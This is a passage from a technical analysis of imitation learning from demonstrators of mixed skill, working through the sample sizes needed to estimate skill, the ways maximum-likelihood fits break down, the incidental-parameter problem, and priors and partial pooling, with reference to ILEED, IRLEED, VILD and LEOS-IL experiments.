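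The same arithmetic helps interpret the two ranking tests by Beliaev and colleagues. In chess, the weakest fifth of players had an estimated skill of 0.9207 and the strongest fifth 0.9329. If each position offers ten moves and the learned policy always picks the same one, telling apart two players with these skills takes about 4,100 moves from each. The two strongest groups, at 0.9328 and 0.9329, would need about 56 million moves each. The database held about ten million games, or about two million per group, so reaching that total would take an average of 28 moves per game with only kings and pawns on the board. The order of the top two groups could easily be due to chance.

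In the Obstacles grid world, by contrast, sampling error seems too small to explain the poor ranking of demonstrators with skills from 0.15 to 0.85. If ten such demonstrators each gave only 100 independent actions and the policy were known, about 5% of their pairs would be ranked in the wrong order, but the published ranking loss was 0.27. This supports the earlier suspicion that some training runs found a bad policy.

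### Too few mistakes to measure

The rationality coefficient β raises a different problem, because it has no upper limit. When two options differ in value by 1, the Boltzmann rule gives the better one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so a person who picks it k times out of n has a maximum-likelihood estimate of β = log(k/(n − k)). If the person never picks the worse option, the estimate is infinite.

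| True β | Better option chosen | All 10 choices correct | All 50 choices correct | Standard error after 500 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.3% | Almost never | 0.09 |
| 1 | 73% | 4% | Almost never | 0.10 |
| 2 | 88% | 28% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 71% | 0.55 |

Gradient ascent never reaches an infinite estimate, so the problem is easy to miss. Suppose β starts at 1, all ten of a person's choices are correct, and gradient ascent on the average log-likelihood uses a step size of 0.05. The estimate of β is about 1.9 after 100 steps, 3.9 after 1,000 and 6.2 after 10,000, so the final value depends on how long training lasted. In a joint fit, that value also determines how strongly this person's ten choices constrain the shared reward.

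Beliaev and Pedarsani used a step size of 0.05 for β in their grid world and 0.2 for the shared reward. In the Atari games, they left β and the bias networks unchanged for the first 300,000 of a million training steps. Such settings prevent extreme estimates by keeping them close to a common starting value, but the strength of this protection depends on the training schedule, not on how much each person recorded.

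People with very low β make many mistakes but hardly differ from one another. Telling β = 0.1 from β = 0.2 at two standard errors takes about 3,200 choices from each person. This is twice the 1,600 given earlier for temperatures of 5 and 10, because the earlier figure compared one person's estimate with a fixed value rather than with another estimate. A person with β = 0.2 has about a 20% chance of picking the worse option more than half the time in 50 choices, in which case the best non-negative estimate of β is zero.

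Low skill is much easier to measure when the options differ more in value. If the difference is 16 instead of 1, people with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 choose correctly 83% and 96% of the time, and about 53 choices from each are enough to tell them apart. For any β, a choice is most informative when the person gets it right about 92% of the time. The most informative difference in value is therefore smaller for experts than for novices, so a researcher who can choose the starting situations should include both small and large differences.

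### Steps that carry little information

Most recorded steps are less informative than these test questions. If all four actions are equally good in some state, the shared policy gives each a probability of 25%, the same as choosing at random, so the person's choice there is no evidence of skill. Estimates are also much less precise when the shared policy only mildly prefers one action. If it gives that action a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, the standard error for ρ = 0.8 after 50 actions is 0.15 instead of 0.07. Reducing it to 0.07 takes about five times as many actions.

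Successive steps also depend on one another. Suppose an operator fumbles for two seconds while the robot records 20 actions per second. The fumble enters the likelihood as 40 separate mistakes, although the operator made only one. If mistakes k steps apart have correlation r^k, n steps carry about as much information as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.8, 500 steps are equivalent to about 56 independent steps, and the standard error for ρ = 0.8 is 0.06 rather than 0.02.

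A safer calculation treats each trajectory as a single unit. The learner samples whole trajectories with replacement, refits the model, and repeats this many times to measure how much the skill estimate varies. Each Robomimic operator gave 50 demonstrations, which is enough for this. The method doesn't work with one trajectory per person, as in the main text's account of IRLEED's Hopper test, because every resample of that person's data would be the same.

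Skilled people may also provide fewer steps. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues point out that their simulated experts reach the goal sooner, so each expert trajectory contains less information and the skill estimate may be less accurate. Experts' skill is then harder to estimate both because they record fewer steps and because they make mistakes less often. When trajectories are scarce, their method can update its estimate after every action instead of waiting for the trajectory to end. This gives an earlier estimate but adds no information once the trajectory is complete.

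### A perfect fit to one action

With continuous actions, a joint fit can fail completely. Suppose each person's actions scatter around a shared target with a Gaussian spread of their own, and one person has recorded a single action u. Its probability density under variance c is

(1/√(2πc)) exp(−(u − μ)²/(2c)),

where μ is the shared target in that state. If the learner sets μ = u, the exponential equals 1. Shrinking c then raises the density without limit, and the joint likelihood with it, however badly the other people fit. The maximum-likelihood solution declares this person perfect on the evidence of one action.

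Whether training finds this solution depends on how flexible the shared policy is. Suppose the one person turns a joint by 14 degrees, while others turn it 100 times in the same state with a mean of 10 degrees and a variance of 4. Moving the target to 14 raises the others' variance around it to 20 and lowers the log-likelihood by 80. Each hundredfold reduction in c adds back only 2.3, so the false solution has the higher likelihood only when c falls to about 10⁻⁶⁸, which training would probably never reach.

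However, if the person acted in a state that nobody else visited, a flexible network can move its target there to u without fitting anyone else's actions less well. The likelihood rises as soon as the target starts moving toward u. If the person took several actions in different states, the network may fit all of them exactly. Two different actions in exactly the same state would prevent the collapse, but continuous states almost never repeat.

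The danger applies to models with a separate variance for each person, such as VILD. ILEED can't make one person's spread smaller than the shared spread, because ρ never exceeds 1, but the shared spread could collapse around an isolated action. In models with discrete actions, the likelihood is bounded because no action can have a probability above 1. Setting a minimum variance is a simple fix for the continuous models, but the estimated variance of the person who looks most consistent will often equal that minimum, which then determines that person's weight.

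Even without a collapse, a small variance is hard to estimate. If the shared policy in VILD has a variance of 1 and a person's noise adds c = 0.1, then 50 one-dimensional actions give an estimate of c with a standard error of 0.22. About a third of the time, the observed variance is below 1, so the best estimate of c is zero.

### More people, more unknowns

Adding people doesn't necessarily solve these problems, because each new person adds another unknown skill level to estimate. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the general problem in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* (1948). They distinguished structural parameters, which all the data share, from incidental parameters, which each affect only a few observations. In the models here, the policy or reward is structural and each person's skill is incidental.

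Their best-known example has many objects, each measured twice with the same instrument. Maximum likelihood estimates each object's size as the midpoint of its two measurements. The midpoint is closer to the measurements than the true size is, so the deviations look too small, and the estimated variance of the instrument approaches half the true value. Measuring more objects doesn't correct this, but measuring each object more often reduces the error, because with n measurements per object the estimate approaches (n − 1)/n of the true variance.

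When demonstrators' errors scatter evenly around a shared target, having to estimate each person's variance makes the estimate of the target less precise but doesn't bias it. Errors to the left and right are equally likely, so misjudging a person's skill doesn't shift the estimate on average. With many people and n actions each, where n is at least 3, the estimate is as precise as if the learner had known everyone's variance but had only n − 2 actions from each. The learner therefore loses 40% of the information with five actions per person, and 4% with 50.

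The joint fit can still be worthwhile with so few demonstrations. Suppose half of the people have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half have a standard deviation of 1. With five actions each, weighting all actions equally produces an estimate of the target with about 15 times the error variance of the joint fit's estimate.

In ILEED's discrete model, having only a few demonstrations per person biases the learned shared policy. Suppose a state has two actions, the true shared policy takes the first 80% of the time, and ten people follow it perfectly, recording five actions each. The chance that at least one of them takes the first action all five times is 98%. When this happens, the likelihood is highest for a shared policy that always takes the first action, and the model attributes other people's departures from it to low skill. With plentiful data, the true policy would be among the best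 fits, along with policies that favor the first action more strongly, but here it fits worse than always taking the first action. Even at 50 actions each, the best-fitting policy that favors the first action least still takes it about 89% of the time. The bias is harmless if the program always takes the learned policy's most frequent action, but it matters when the best policy mixes several actions.

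Fitting a shared reward with a separate β for each person can give even worse estimates. Suppose everyone has β = 1 and chooses once at each of two junctions. The better road saves one minute at the first junction and two at the second, and each minute is worth one unit of reward. About 24% of people choose correctly only at the second junction, and about 9% only at the first.

The learner tries to estimate the ratio of the two unknown values. The best fit for people who got only the second junction right is that they chose at random at the first and were certain to choose correctly at the second, which requires an enormous ratio. The best fit for people who got only the first right is β = 0, and raising the ratio doesn't worsen that fit. The estimated ratio is therefore infinite even though the true ratio is two, and adding people makes this outcome more certain.

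Individual reward biases, as in IRLEED, cause a similar distortion if the learner doesn't penalize them. Suppose drivers differ in how much they like a coast road, and each chooses a road twice, once with a toll on the coast road and once without. Removing the toll raises the coast road's value by 1 for every driver, and β is fixed at 1. Drivers who take the same road both times give the learner no information about the toll's effect, because a strong enough preference explains both choices.

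Among drivers who switch roads, the Boltzmann rule implies that 73% take the coast road on the day without the toll. The learner fits each switcher a personal bias exactly halfway between the two situations. If it estimates the effect of the toll as δ, it predicts that a switcher takes the coast road on the day without the toll with probability 1/(1 + e^(−δ/2)). To match 73%, δ must be 2, twice the true value. IRLEED's penalty on biases reduces this error.

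LEOS-IL fails in another way, because knowing who produced a state–action pair helps only when the same person produced others. If every person contributes a single pair, each estimated skill is 0 or 1, depending on that pair's label. A flexible network can then split the pairs into any two equal halves, and every such split explains the identities equally well.

Small samples would also undermine the check for failed runs, in which Pan and colleagues require the skill estimates to have a variance of at least 0.0005. If everyone has a true skill of 0.1 and contributes 50 pairs, sampling error alone produces a variance of about 0.0018, so the run would pass even though the demonstrators don't differ. The check worked in a setting where sampling error hardly mattered, because with 5,000 pairs each it produces a variance of only 0.000018.

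### How much data the studies used

Few published experiments have many demonstrators who each contribute only a little. The table gives the number of demonstrators and how much each contributed.

| Study and test | Demonstrators | Data from each | Did the amount per person vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, simulated driving | One at a time | Up to 20 or 40 trajectories | Yes |
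| Beliaev and colleagues, restarts in grid worlds | 10 | 1,000 pairs, possibly the total for all ten | No |
| Beliaev and colleagues, three rooms | 3 | 10,000 pairs, possibly the total for all three | No |
| Beliaev and colleagues, robot arm | 2 to 6 | 50 demonstrations | No |
| Beliaev and Pedarsani, grid world | 5 | 40 trajectories | No |
| Beliaev and Pedarsani, Atari | 2 sources | 5 or 10 trajectories | No |
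| Pan and colleagues, locomotion | 2 to 8 | 5,000 pairs | No |

Only Carreno-Medrano and colleagues varied the number of trajectories each person gave. The error in their skill estimates fell as that number rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for the method with a finite list of hypotheses and −0.22 for the search method. These correlations combine people of all skill levels, and errors in temperature are far larger for unskilled people, so we can probably learn little about experts from them. With the finite list, regret came close to zero after about ten trajectories, before the reward weights had settled. A user who wants only a good policy may therefore need less data than one who wants to understand the person.

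Pan and colleagues argue that sparse data can bias ILEED's skill estimates, but they didn't test this by reducing the number of pairs from each demonstrator. When they varied the number of demonstrators, each still gave 5,000 pairs, so the total rose from 10,000 to 40,000. A test of sparse data would instead divide a fixed total among more people.

The recovery results for LEOS-IL also leave out the sampling error described here. For a true skill of 0.5, a random sample of 5,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.007, yet the average error with six demonstrators in the general Ant test was about 0.0003. The number of good pairs seems to have been fixed in advance, since the good pairs in the general test add up to exactly 15,000 in every task. The results show that LEOS-IL can count the good pairs in a given data set, which is easier than predicting how a person will act next time.

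### Priors and averages over skill

A prior can prevent infinite estimates. The simplest version adds one imaginary correct choice and one imaginary mistake to every person's record. Ten correct choices out of ten then become 11 out of 12, and β is log 11 ≈ 2.4. After 500 real choices, the two imaginary ones barely change the estimate, unless the person made almost no mistakes.

The choice of prior matters most for people with little data. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues put a bell-shaped prior on temperature with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a centre of about 5, which is at the unskilled end of the range they tested. This prior gives a temperature of 0.5 about a ninetieth of the weight it gives a temperature of 5. If a person's true temperature is 0.5, it takes about 18 choices between options that differ in value by 1 to offset this difference in weight.

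Averaging over skill, instead of picking the single best value, deals with the incidental parameters directly. The learner assumes a distribution g of skill in the population, with adjustable parameters η, and maximises

L(θ, η) = Π_i ∫ g(κ | η) Π_(s,a) in D_i P(a | s, θ, κ) dκ.

This gives the probability of each person's recordings, averaged over all the skills that person might have. The number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of people. When skill is a single number such as ρ, the learner can replace the integral with a sum over perhaps 20 values. Averaging over a whole reward bias, as IRLEED would require, takes much more computation.

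In the example of ten people with five actions each, this method would compare all the runs with what we would expect if everyone were equally skilled, so it wouldn't treat one person's lucky run as proof of a sharper policy. The ambiguity of scale would still remain.

The average also gives more sensible individual estimates. Suppose every ρ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, and a person chooses the right one of four actions five times out of five. The average ρ, weighted by how well each value fits those five choices, is 0.81, while maximum likelihood gives 1. ILEED returns only the best-fitting value, though Beliaev and colleagues list uncertainty over skill among their plans for future work.

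### Partial pooling

The learner can also use data from the other demonstrators to improve each person's estimate. The crudest method is to put people into groups and estimate one skill per group, as in the chess test. Ten people with five actions each supply 50 actions, which lowers the standard error of their average to about 0.07. However, this method ignores differences in skill within each group.

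Partial pooling combines the two estimates. Let τ be the standard deviation of true skill between people, and SE the standard error of one person's own estimate. The pooled estimate is

w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = τ²/(τ² + SE²).

With little data, SE is large and w is small, so the estimate moves most of the way to the group average. The table assumes the group's average skill is 0.8, τ is 0.1, and the learner knows both. The last three columns give the typical error of each method.

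| Actions per person | Weight w on own estimate | Own estimate only | Group average only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If a person takes the right action three times out of five, the estimate of their skill from their own data alone is 0.47, and partial pooling raises it to 0.74. For a person who is right 30 times out of 50, the estimate from their own data is also 0.47, but partial pooling raises it only to 0.57.

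With five actions per person, partial pooling has less than half the error of separate estimates, but it barely improves on giving everyone the group average. Five actions contain little information about a person, and weighting the estimates differently can't add more. Separate estimates become more accurate than the group average at about 23 actions per person.

If everyone gives the same number of actions, partial pooling also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it pulls all estimates towards the same point by the same proportion. It can change the ranking when the numbers differ. For example, before pooling, someone with five right out of five has an estimate of 1 and outranks someone with 47 out of 50, whose estimate is 0.92. After pooling, the first person's estimate is 0.84 and the second's is 0.88, so their order reverses.

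The standard error in the formula should be calculated from the group's typical skill, not the person's own record. Otherwise, a perfect record of five actions would give a standard error of zero, so w would be 1 and the least reliable estimate would not be pooled at all.

In practice, the learner must also estimate τ, the standard deviation of true skill across people. The variance between people's separate skill estimates equals τ² plus the average squared standard error (SE²), so subtracting the average SE² from that variance gives an estimate of τ². With five actions each, SE² is 0.045 and τ² is only 0.01, so it would take about 250 people to show at two standard errors that skill differs at all. With 50 actions each, about 18 people would be enough. A project with six demonstrators and a few actions from each has too little data to estimate how strongly to pool, so it has to take τ from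 a similar data set or from judgement.

IRLEED's penalty on reward biases resembles partial pooling because it pulls each person's reward towards the shared one. In partial pooling, however, the pull weakens as a person provides more data. Beliaev and Pedarsani apply a penalty weight of 0.01 to the outputs of each bias network. If the learner averages this penalty over the recorded steps, as it does the likelihood, the penalty's strength relative to the likelihood stays the same however much a person records. The penalty also doesn't apply to β, so it doesn't directly prevent an extreme β.

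The formula for w suits skills that cluster around an average. It works badly for ILEED's first test population, where one demonstrator has a skill of 0.99 and nine have 0.01. Someone who knew that everyone was one of these two types, and knew which of the four actions was right, could do much better by calculating the probability that a person belongs to each type. Each person starts with a 10% chance of being the expert. After five right actions out of five, that rises to about 99%, because a demonstrator with a skill of 0.01 would get all five right only about once in 900 tries. A few demonstrations are enough to find an expert among people acting at random, but not to rank people who are all fairly good.
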